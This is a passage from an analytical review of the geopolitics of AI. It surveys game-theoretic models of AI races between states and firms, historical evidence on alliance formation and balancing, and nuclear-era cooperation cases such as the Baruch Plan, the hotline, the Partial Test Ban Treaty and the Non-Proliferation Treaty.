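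In this model, the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do (*q* = *r* in the worked example), so joining a race adds no danger and harmony never appears under normal assumptions. However large the catastrophe, mutual acceleration remains stable once each side expects it. Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Restraint is then easier to sustain if both think AGI is far off and caution brings reasonably large benefits in the meantime. Believing that AGI is close makes cooperation harder, even if nobody's view of the danger changes.

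*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion from a similar model. Tan, a finance scholar, assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, that the rival is already accelerating and that ruin strikes both sides alike. Each player's expected loss from ruin is then the same whether it races or holds back, so it does not affect the choice. Setting *q* equal to *r* in the worked example has the same effect, since racing against a racer is better by 10 whether the risk is 1% or 90%. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy AGI although they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Warning shots do not help because they do not change the prize, but sharing the prize or making the deployer liable for the damage could.

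The two results are compatible because Abraham and colleagues ask whether states would start a race, while Tan asks whether they would stop one. Tan's cancellation holds only if a state's own racing adds nothing to the danger, which is doubtful for loss of control. A second rushed programme adds another chance of an accident, and pressure from a rival may make the leader more careless. If both effects are large, staying out lowers the risk of extinction even when the rival won't stop, but if almost all the danger comes from whoever is ahead, Tan's result is closer to the truth.

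Roussel and colleagues model states that choose between pausing and racing to build superintelligence, and they allow a catastrophe to outweigh a safe victory. If two states are equally capable, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas imply that a state answers a pause with a pause if it considers catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. It pauses against a racing rival only if it considers catastrophe about 8.9 times as bad. Between those figures, the states face a trust dilemma, in which each would pause if the other paused but race if the other raced. If the winner's advantage falls by 30%, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a government that expects a smaller prize would pause at a lower level of concern about catastrophe.

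In all of these models except RAND's many-round one, states cannot easily respond to each other during the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed continuously. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once the leading firm's capability passes it, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. They find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, that both racing and keeping pace with safety research are stable when it is intermediate, and that a permanent all-out race is no longer stable when it is high. This progression from low to high risk matches the table above. They study firms that care only about profit, but think the results might apply to competition between the United States and China.

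Their boundaries depend on three quantities: α, how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits; β, how fast its rival's progress lowers them; and *g*, the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible development. Pacing becomes possible once the risk, expressed as a constant rate, reaches (1 − *g*)(α − β), and all-out racing stops being stable above (1 − *g*)α. Between these thresholds, pacing would be stable but the players can still get stuck in a race. This range has a width of (1 − *g*)β, so it grows as a rival's progress does more harm to a firm's profits. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds.

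Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative shared risks could make cooperation possible in a game between the United States and China that otherwise ends in mutual sabotage. In most of the recent models, enough shared danger can make restraint stable, but racing also remains stable under a wide range of conditions, so fear alone does not get the players out of a race.

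### Leaders, laggards and a bargain to share technology

Most of the models so far treat the two sides as equals, but relative position was already central to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Teams differ in capability, and each chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so the team with the most capability after subtracting its precautions wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. In this model, danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It can also rise when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that learns it is in a close race has reason to drop its precautions. Roussel and colleagues object that the model treats a catastrophe as no worse than total defeat, which rules out the possibility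 that fear of extinction outweighs fear of losing.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which knowledge accumulates over time. In each period, two states can deploy the most powerful version of a technology they know how to build, deploy a weaker version that they understand better, or wait. A failure harms both. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the laggard stays out until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on an unsafe version, and the danger falls when it catches up. The results of a laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), are consistent with this. Keeping a very hostile rival just slightly behind may therefore be riskier than letting it catch up, which complicates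 the case for restricting chip exports to preserve a lead.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can increase the total risk, because states respond to it by deploying more powerful versions sooner. This happens less between bitter enemies, who are already deploying riskier versions. So a government that withholds safety methods because its rival would only go faster has a weaker case against a bitter enemy than against a milder competitor.

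Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask whether the leader in an AI race could get the laggard to drop out by sharing technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear power and checks that they do not divert it to weapons. In their model, two states build up ordinary AI knowledge, which benefits them immediately, until one of them crosses an unknown threshold to transformative AI. Research sometimes causes a failure that harms both states. Under the deal, the laggard stops its own research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes.

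When the everyday benefits of AI are low, a laggard far enough behind gives up anyway. When those benefits are higher and the stakes of the final breakthrough are high, the bargain may work only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A laggard close behind would rather try to win, and a leader far ahead sees no need to share. In one case that Stafford and Trager computed, the bargain held at a gap of two discoveries, but the laggard broke it at a gap of one and the leader broke it at three or more. In this middle range, higher stakes make the leader more willing to share, because it would lose more if the laggard won.

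A leader can sometimes get a laggard to stop racing by sharing technology when paying it would fail. If the leader pays, the gap widens until the laggard can no longer race effectively, and the leader then stops paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to start racing again. In some cases this bargain holds even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, or the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered.

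Stafford and Trager compare the deal to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. An AI version would require more of the laggard, which would have to let its rival reach transformative AI first and trust the rival not to use that power to dominate it. Since AI capability is hard to measure, the two governments might also disagree about whether they were in the range where the deal works.

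### Relative gains

Realists worry about *relative gains*, meaning that a rival may benefit more from a deal. In 1988 Joseph Grieco expressed this as a formula in which a state's satisfaction is *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own payoff, *W* is its rival's, and *k* is how much it cares about the gap. Setting *k* = 0.5 in the worked example doubles the threshold in both conditions for restraint, from 0.10 to 0.20. At the risks that produced harmony, 12% and 30%, racing alone is now worth 8, holding back against a racer −32, and mutual racing −30. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma again, even though the risks are the same.

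A catastrophe that hits both states equally does not change the gap between them, so a state that cared only about the gap would ignore the risk of extinction. No government cares only about the gap, but the more weight a government puts on its rival's gains, the greater a common danger must be to restrain it.

In a 1991 reply to Grieco, Duncan Snidal showed that concern for relative gains blocks cooperation much less when there are many states, since a gain by one rival matters less to a state that has several. This result offers little reassurance about AI, where two countries lead. Robert Powell, also replying in 1991, argued that states need not care about relative gains for their own sake. They worry about a rival's gain when the rival could turn it into force against them without suffering too much damage itself, so cooperation becomes easier when war would be too destructive. Whether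 AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent is therefore a central question. If it cannot, a lead in AI is less useful for coercion, and a state gains less by racing while its rival holds back.

### Inspection that helps an attacker

A trust dilemma seems to call for inspection, since each state would hold back if it could see the other doing so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why rivals seldom manage this even though arms are expensive. Their answer, as Katzke and Futerman summarise it, is that inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to endanger the state they inspect. Inspectors checking that a base holds no banned missiles, for example, also learn what it does hold and where. Limiting what they see would leave the other side unsure of compliance, so the host may prefer the cost of an arms race to the risk of attack.

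In later work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that this trade-off is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, so that inspectors must look closely, and when the technology is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces, so that close inspection reveals a lot. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general has both features. They think a project to build superintelligence would be different, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that a state could keep separate from its military's computers. They also argue that a state should accept more exposure when the alternative is worse. In the worked example, a state that expects to lose 20 from a race has reason to tolerate more intrusive inspection than one that expects to lose 5.

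Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the argument weakens if developers learn to spread training over many small sites or to need much less computing power. Fudenberg and Koh show that if a firm can see its rival's internal models only after a lag, the rival can cheat and build a lead before the firm responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing then survives only if the lag is short enough. Disclosing unreleased models early would help, but it would also show rivals what to steal or sabotage.

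### What the models cannot show

Game theorists can work out what a government should do given its beliefs about the danger, the prize and its rival, but they put those beliefs into their models as assumptions. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same perceptions and note that different perceptions would change the strategies. Roussel and colleagues, who leave differing beliefs to future work, cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes as signs that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. These signs do not show whether leaders consider that harm a small fraction of the prize, 1.6 times as large or nine times as large.

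Observing that two states are racing does not show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state prefers to race whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather stop if the other did, but they may still race because each expects the other to. Telling the two apart requires knowing what each government would do if it were convinced that the other had stopped.

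## What historical data on alliances show

Scholars have tested alliance theory by looking for times when a state became dangerous and checking whether others joined forces against it. The results vary, largely because scholars disagree about how to tell whether a state was dangerous and what counts as opposing it.

### Walt in the Middle East

In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt examined 36 Middle Eastern alliances from 1955 to 1979, which involved 86 decisions by individual governments. Earlier writers on the balance of power had drawn most of their evidence from Europe's great powers, whereas states in the Middle East were weaker, changed partners often and quarrelled over ideology. Walt used diplomatic history to work out the motive for each decision and classified the great majority as balancing. Bandwagoning was rare, and the states that did it were mostly weak and isolated.

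The governments Walt studied worried mainly about their neighbours and little about the global balance between the United States and the Soviet Union. Egypt wanted Soviet weapons because of Israel and rival Arab governments, whatever it thought of American power. A government choosing between American and Chinese AI today may also be thinking mostly about a hostile neighbour. Walt also found that Arab rulers often threatened one another with propaganda, since a popular leader such as Egypt's Gamal Abdel Nasser could turn another country's people against their ruler. The threats in his data were therefore political as well as military.

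The main objection is that Walt knew which alliances had formed when he judged whom each government feared. An alliance usually has an obvious target, and a historian can nearly always use one of Walt's four unweighted factors to explain why a government feared it. A stricter test would have someone rank each government's threats year by year without knowing its allies. Walt also started from alliances that had formed, so his count mostly leaves out governments that felt threatened but did nothing.

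Walt's result also depends on his definition of balancing. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, call an action balancing only if it aims to stop a state that might dominate the whole international system. If a state allies with that potential hegemon against a local rival, they call it bandwagoning. Walt would call the same choice balancing if the local rival was the greater threat. Under the stricter rule, some of the superpower alliances he counts as balancing would count as bandwagoning.

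### Land powers and sea powers

Jack Levy and William Thompson used European history since 1495 to test the view, held by Waltz and others, that balancing predominates. They measured danger as the leading state's share of military power, which avoids Walt's hindsight problem because it does not depend on who later allied with whom. They then checked whether other great powers had formed coalitions against the leading state.

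*Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007) summarises European results published in 2005. It reports that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against leading land powers that were weaker than that. If the same threshold applies to AI, other states might tolerate a leader for years and unite only when its lead became extreme, which could be too late if the last stage of development is fast.

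Five centuries of data contain few independent cases, however. The usual list of states that came close to dominating Europe is the Habsburgs, France under Louis XIV and again under Napoleon, and Germany in the two world wars. Measuring only power also leaves out intentions, which Walt thought especially important, and counting only coalitions leaves out states that responded by arming themselves.

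Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that coalitions against the leading power were much less frequent in the global maritime system than in the European system. As sea power became more concentrated, maritime coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller. Alliances with the leading sea power were larger and more frequent than alliances against it.

Their explanation is that a large army can cross a border, seize land and depose a government, while a navy mostly protects trade. They add, in a passage reproduced in American Power's *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), that the leading sea power is usually also the leading economy, as the Netherlands, Britain and the United States were in turn. Other states may resent its terms of trade, but they fear invasion much more. They may ally with it for help against a land power, for economic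 gain or for a share of the spoils of a war they expect it to win.

#### Which does an AI leader resemble?

At present, a country that leads in AI has much in common with a sea power. Its companies make money from foreign customers without needing foreign territory. It can offer other states chips, models and protection against cyberattack. Levy and Thompson also think maritime powers threaten one another more than they threaten land powers. If AI works the same way, the second-strongest AI country will oppose the leader, while most others will trade with the leader or seek its help. That would fit a world in which China resists American leadership in AI and many other countries buy American products.

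The case for comparing AI to land powers depends on what AI might become able to do. States feared land powers because they could destroy states' resources and remove their governments. An AI system that could shut down a country's electricity, or find and disable its nuclear weapons, would make some of this possible without an army. Katzke and Futerman's argument about superintelligence assumes a decisive military advantage of roughly this kind. If governments come to share that assumption, Levy and Thompson's findings on land powers become the better guide to how they will respond.

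The sea-power comparison is also less reassuring for small countries, because Levy and Thompson limit their claim to the sovereignty of other leading powers. Britain took control of India and Egypt while it was the leading sea power. A weak state could reasonably fear an AI leader that Russia or France could tolerate.

Misjudging a leading state can be dangerous even when no coalition forms against it. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) argue that naval forces, because they are mobile and stealthy, make a state's priorities ambiguous and cause errors in assessing the local balance of power. AI capability is even harder to observe, since a laboratory can keep its best model unreleased. On this view, the absence of an alliance against an AI leader would be weak evidence of how likely its rivals are to miscalculate.

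### Balancing outside modern Europe

Levy and Thompson limit balance-of-power theory to Europe and perhaps a few other continental systems. Kaufman and colleagues tested Waltz's broader claim, that hegemony leads to balance in every age, on cases that few international relations scholars had studied. The cases include the Assyrian empire, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China in the centuries before its unification, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) combines the eight case studies in one article.

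Kaufman and colleagues tried to test balance-of-power theory generously. They asked whether each system stayed balanced, and also whether states at least tried to balance by allying, arming or copying the strongest state's methods. If they had looked only at outcomes, they would have rejected the theory immediately, because one state repeatedly came to dominate. They conclude that scholars drew most of their beliefs about balancing from modern European history, and that many of those beliefs fail elsewhere.

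They offer several reasons why states fail to stop a rising hegemon:

- Threatened states pass the buck to one another.
- States are often unsure which power is the real danger. By helping a distant power against a nearer one, they may put the distant one in charge.
- The rising power can break up a coalition by making separate offers to its members.
- Copying a rival's successful reforms hurts powerful people at home, who then block them.

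All of these could hinder a coalition against an AI leader. The second is especially relevant while two countries are ahead, because a government that joins the United States or China against the other helps a potential hegemon. The fourth is a problem for governments that would have to override their own companies, ministries or trade unions to catch up.

Empires also grew when rulers found better ways to administer conquered land. AI would be such an improvement if it let a few officials monitor and govern a large population. This extends the argument of Kaufman and colleagues, who wrote in 2007 and did not discuss AI.

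Their results do not count directly against Walt's theory, because they concern opposition to the most powerful state, not the most threatening one. The gains from conquest were also different in the ancient systems. In farming societies, a ruler who took land became richer and stronger almost automatically. Today, a conqueror who seized chip factories might find that the engineers had left and foreign suppliers had stopped deliveries.

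The political scientist Daniel Nexon discussed four books on balance-of-power theory in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009) and concluded that the evidence contradicts the theory's stronger versions. He thought a weaker version might hold, but only if it separated the mechanisms Waltz described from the outcomes he predicted, so that states may face pressure to balance without any balance resulting.

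### Schroeder's objection

Paul Schroeder thought the theory failed even in Europe. In a 1994 article, *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory*, he argued that between 1648 and 1945 threatened states often did something other than balance. Many *hid*, by declaring neutrality or hoping that the danger would pass. Some bandwagoned. Others tried what he called *transcending*, which meant agreeing on rules or institutions to settle a quarrel outside power politics.

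How much balancing the Napoleonic Wars show depends on how one counts it. Prussia stayed neutral from 1795 to 1806 while France overran its neighbours. Russia allied with Napoleon in 1807, and Austria sent troops to join his invasion of Russia in 1812. The coalition that finally defeated him came together after that invasion had destroyed most of his army. Checking whether a coalition against France existed at some point in each decade will therefore turn up plenty of balancing, but following one government from year to year will reveal much more hiding and bandwagoning.

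Schroeder's article shows that the alternatives were common, but not how common, because he did not sample or count cases. For AI, the most interesting alternative is transcending, the only one in which rivals who feel threatened respond by building something together. But the dangers that Schroeder's statesmen tried to transcend were mostly wars and disputes with one another, which they could end by agreeing. Two governments that settled their disputes would still have to find a way to control their AI systems.

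### Two centuries of treaties

Statistical work on alliances relies heavily on the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) dataset, which the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds directs and which begins in 1815. Its coders read each treaty and record whether the members promised to defend one another, join an attack, stay neutral, refrain from attacking one another, or consult in a crisis. An alliance in ATOP can therefore be a pact between enemies, such as the 1939 non-aggression treaty between Germany and the Soviet Union.

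Researchers cannot survey past leaders about their fears, so they estimate perceived threat indirectly. A common method starts with the states that could plausibly attack a given country, usually its neighbours and the great powers. The researcher removes those whose foreign policies resemble the country's own, then adds up the power of the rest. The usual index of power averages a state's shares of the world's soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, energy use, population and urban population.

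This method removes Walt's hindsight problem because researchers apply the same formula whether or not an alliance followed. However, they usually judge whether two states' foreign policies are alike by comparing their alliances, so they are using old alliances to identify the threat that should explain new ones. The power index also omits computing capacity and chips, so two states with the same factories and armies would look equally dangerous even if one had far better AI.

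Jesse Johnson's *External Threat and Alliance Formation* (2017) concluded that states do form alliances in response to threats. *Threats at Home and Abroad* (Edry, Johnson and Leeds, 2021) reported that researchers had struggled to find a consistent relationship between external threat and alliance formation. The size of the effect thus varies with the measure and the sample, and no single figure for it would be trustworthy.

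Even a strong effect of threat on alliances would look small in absolute terms, because new alliances are rare. If one in a thousand pairs of countries signed a defence pact in an ordinary year and a serious threat tripled that rate, about 997 in every thousand threatened pairs would still sign nothing that year. Threat can therefore cause alliances and still be a poor predictor of whether two particular governments will form one.

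Edry and colleagues suggest that the results are mixed partly because studies that count only hostile states miss the many military threats that come from domestic and transnational armed groups. A government with peaceful neighbours might look safe in such a study but want an ally because it fears a civil war. This fits David's idea of omnibalancing, and it matters for AI because it suggests that states may also band together against dangers that don't come from a foreign government. However, rebels and terrorists resemble states more than a runaway AI system does, since they have people to arrest and demands to negotiate over.

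### Similar governments and old friends

Threat is one of several explanations for which states ally with each other. In 1991 Randolph Siverson and Juliann Emmons found that democracies in the twentieth century allied with one another more often than chance would predict. In 2000 Brian Lai and Dan Reiter, using data from 1816 to 1992, found a narrower pattern. States with similar political systems were more likely to ally after 1945, but two democracies were no more likely to do so than two autocracies.

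Douglas Gibler and Scott Wolford objected in 2006 that studies of whether democracies ally with one another often count every year in which an alliance exists, which mixes up forming an alliance with keeping one. When they looked only at new alliances, democracies were not especially likely to ally with one another. They argued that states often joined alliances first and became democratic later, once their borders were safer. If so, the membership of a group of democracies that coordinates on AI may reflect old security ties more than a shared preference for democratic AI.

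Two states are also more likely to ally if they already have an ally in common, as Skyler Cranmer, Bruce Desmarais and Justin Kirkland found in 2012. This supports the objection that the measures against China that Papageorgiou and colleagues studied may only have extended existing alliances.

States sometimes ally against a common enemy despite opposing ideologies and bad relations, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against Germany. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler, 2019) presents a formal model of such partnerships. In the model, allies who distrust one another commit more resources to the fight and rely less on each other, so they are more likely to win. The weaker ally has to commit a larger share of its resources. Mutual suspicion can therefore strengthen a joint effort against an enemy that force can defeat. It would be less useful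 against loss of control of AI, because rivals who responded to their distrust by building stronger AI would increase the danger they had allied to reduce.

### How often allies keep their word

An alliance is worth forming only if its members will probably honour it. Estimates of how often they do so in war differ widely.

| Study | Period | Share of commitments honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Sabrosky (1980) | 1816–1965 | 27% |
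| Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell (2000) | 1816–1944 | About 75% |
| Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann (2018) | 1816–2003 | 50% (66% before 1945, 22% after) |

Much of the gap between Sabrosky's findings and those of Leeds and her co-authors comes from how they interpreted the allies' promises. Sabrosky looked mainly at whether a state fought beside its ally. Leeds and her co-authors read the treaties to check whether the war triggered the promise. Under that approach, a state that had promised only to stay neutral kept its promise by staying out of the war.

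Berkemeier and Fuhrmann also found that states honoured 78% of neutrality pacts and 74% of offensive pacts, but only 41% of defence pacts and 37% of non-aggression pacts. Non-aggression pacts are the most similar to a promise of restraint in AI, since each side agrees not to do something that it could do and might benefit from. It is discouraging that states honoured so few of them, although the states that sign these pacts usually already have reason to distrust each other.

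All these figures come from alliances tested by war, which may make allies look less reliable than they are. Attackers often leave a state alone if they expect its allies to defend it, and the figures leave out alliances that prevent war in this way. It is also not obvious that treaties cause allies to fight. Johnson pointed out in *Alliance treaty obligations and war intervention* that theorists expected defence pacts to bring members in on the side of the state under attack and offensive pacts to bring them in on the side of the attacker, but that nobody had shown these separate effects.

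States sign treaties even with unreliable partners. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* treats this as a puzzle, since a partner that may not fight adds little to a state's military strength. One explanation is that a state with an unreliable ally can spread the risk by forming other alliances as well. A government worried that its AI supplier might cut it off can likewise use several suppliers.

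### The half of the question these data leave out

The tests use different measures, but nearly all of them look for the same thing, which is a military response to a hostile state.

| Evidence | What counts as a threat | What counts as a response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walt | A state that a government feared, judged from diplomatic history | An alliance that formed | The coder knew the outcome |
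| Levy and Thompson | The leading state's share of land or sea power | An alliance among great powers | Few separate episodes |
| Kaufman and colleagues | A state able to dominate the system | Allying, arming or copying to stop it | A small set of very different cases |
| Treaty statistics | The power of unfriendly states within reach | A new treaty with military promises | A formula stands in for fear |

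These data therefore bear on how states respond to a rival's AI, but hardly on how they respond to AI that nobody controls. Even Edry and colleagues, who go furthest beyond hostile states, study armed enemies. If threats produced alliances in every one of these datasets, that still would not show whether a common danger with no enemy behind it would also produce them.

The historical findings are also hard to apply to a rival's AI, because most of the treaties are promises about war, while governments that work together on AI mostly coordinate export controls, supply chains and technical standards. A state that agrees to restrict chip sales loses revenue but does not promise to fight for anyone, so it may join more readily and leave more easily. Kaufman and colleagues report a dispute about the similar idea of *soft balancing*, in which states use diplomacy and other measures short of a military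 alliance to restrain a stronger state. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander argued in 2005 that this was just ordinary diplomatic friction. Their objection also applies to the weakest grade of balancing in the study by Papageorgiou and colleagues, which consists of diplomatic and policy coordination.

Broadening the search from alliances to looser alignments does not solve the problem. Korolev counts more than 30 interpretations of "alignment" in the literature and very few attempts to measure it objectively. Two researchers could agree on all the facts about an AI partnership and still disagree about whether to include it in their data.

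Alliance data are also a poor source of evidence on cooperation between rivals. They do include non-aggression and consultation pacts, and Gibler showed in 1996 that some alliances exist mainly to settle a territorial dispute between their members. But a narrow arrangement to reduce a shared danger usually contains no promise about what the parties will do in a war, so it does not qualify as an alliance. For example, alliance datasets do not include the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, because both feared an accidental nuclear war.

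## How rivals responded to shared dangers before AI

Evidence on how rival states handle shared dangers comes mainly from case studies, most of them about nuclear weapons. After 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union each feared nuclear weapons in the other's hands, and those weapons might have destroyed them both. Other case studies, from public health, cover dangers that did not come from a state.

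### The Baruch Plan

Fear of an atomic arms race began before anyone had an atomic bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and negotiate over the technology. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many people expected any future major war to wipe out cities and kill millions. Scientists organised and campaigned for international control of atomic energy. In January 1946, with Stalin's agreement, the United Nations set up a commission to study it.

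Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace early efforts to put nuclear weapons under international control, mainly on the American side, because historians know less about Soviet decisions. In March 1946 a group of experts that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the bomb project, wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They thought inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, so they proposed that a UN authority own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no state would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its facilities in stages and give up its bombs last.

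President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" and changed it. He left uranium mining to private companies, called for swift punishment of violators, possibly by atomic attack, and wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters. He also required a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that disarmament come first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, at a time when only the United States had any. The veto would stay, and each state would punish its own violators. In December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

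One obstacle to the Baruch Plan was the order of its steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Another obstacle was the trade-off between transparency and security, since inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States could also have shown it what to bomb. Soviet leaders had reason to worry about this, because several American generals favoured using force before the Soviet Union had a bomb, as the philosopher Bertrand Russell did at one point.

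Neither American nor Soviet leaders feared the bomb as much as the scientists did. American officials expected to keep their monopoly for many years, and few looked more than a decade ahead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American planners. Stalin seems to have feared neither the bomb's effects nor an arms race. The world's stock of nuclear bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

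Game models do not settle what each government would do if it were convinced that the other had stopped, but there is some evidence. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. If Gromyko was right about both men, they were in a prisoner's dilemma, and better assurances would not have helped. A retired diplomat's memory is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Zaidi and Dafoe's judgement that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail. They doubt that clearer policymaking would have saved it, and think success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power on both sides.

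Fear of the bomb did have an effect, though. The United States, the only country with the weapon, officially adopted a control plan more intrusive than anything in the UN Charter. Secretary of State James Byrnes took a hard line until he found that the bomb gave him no leverage over Soviet negotiators, then took up a cooperative plan. But the administration's support was shallow. By mid-1946, it had lost whatever hope it had of agreement and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda. A government's formal proposal to control a dangerous technology is therefore weak evidence that it expects or wants agreement.

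### The hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. For almost two weeks, both governments feared a war that neither wanted, and slow communications made war more likely. American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's most important letters.

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teleprinter line. They used a commercially available encryption machine, so neither had to reveal its own codes. The hotline did not require either side to give up weapons, and it worked only if both used it honestly, which both had reason to do in a crisis. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, they used it partly to explain the movements of their fleets in the Mediterranean.

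Nuclear tests were a more directly shared danger. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and scientists later found radioactive strontium from tests in milk and children's teeth. Fallout crossed borders, so a government could not protect its people by winning the arms race.

CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) compares the talks on the spread of nuclear weapons with two earlier approaches that did not last. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which each side would photograph the other's territory from the air, and Khrushchev dismissed it as spying. In 1958 the nuclear powers stopped testing without agreeing on a system of inspection, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Talks on a permanent ban stalled over underground tests, which can be mistaken for earthquakes. By early 1963 the Americans wanted about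 seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered two or three.

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground. Each side could detect a banned explosion from outside the other's territory, mostly by collecting radioactive debris, so neither had to admit inspectors. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the arms race. Each superpower conducted more than half of its nuclear tests after signing it.

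The missile crisis probably hastened the hotline and test-ban agreements, but the ideas behind them were older. Both governments had proposed better communications earlier in 1962, and test-ban talks had begun in 1958. Fallout was one motive for the test ban, but Kennedy also hoped it would hinder China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman raised the possibility of joint action against the programme with Khrushchev, who was not interested. China and France refused to sign the treaty, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

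### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Five years later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. In return for help with civilian nuclear power, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to admit inspectors. The states that had tested a weapon before 1967 promised to negotiate towards disarmament but set no timetable. More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, and nine now have them.

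The superpowers first had to settle a dispute over West Germany. The United States had considered a joint nuclear force with its NATO allies, which the Soviet Union saw as a way for West Germans to get control of the bomb. The United States dropped the joint force, and the Soviet Union tolerated American bombs in Europe as long as the United States kept control of them. CNA counts this as the only success among its three cases.

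Scholars have explained the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either as a grand bargain, which most states accepted because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, or as a cartel, in which the superpowers kept other states subordinate. Coe and Jane Vaynman combined these explanations in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). In their game-theoretic model, most states comply willingly, and the superpowers coerce the few that do not. Coercion is feasible only because there are few holdouts. The superpowers must also collude, because if only one policed its friends, it would bear the whole burden while its rival took advantage.

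Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers became willing to collude after seeing how nuclear weapons affected alliances. France grew more defiant within NATO after it got the bomb, and China broke with Moscow. To test their model, they collected data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty or broke it. The data supported the model's predictions, and Coe and Vaynman infer that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had doubted.

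The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes the motive in a review in Maddux (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*. Nuti thinks the superpowers worried mainly about each other. While the Soviet Union could barely reach American territory, Washington could risk sharing some nuclear arrangements with its allies. Once a Soviet strike could devastate the United States, giving allies a say over nuclear weapons became too dangerous, as the crises over Berlin and Cuba had shown. Nuti thinks the Soviet Union worried much more about Germany than about China. His account fits the timing of the change in American policy better, while Coe and Vaynman explain why both superpowers kept pressing their own allies long afterwards.

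On either account, general fear of nuclear weapons did little to bring about the treaty. Each superpower wanted to keep the bomb away from particular states, and the treaty preserved the lead both already had. If this precedent applies, the United States and China could find it easier to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and smaller states than to limit their own capabilities.

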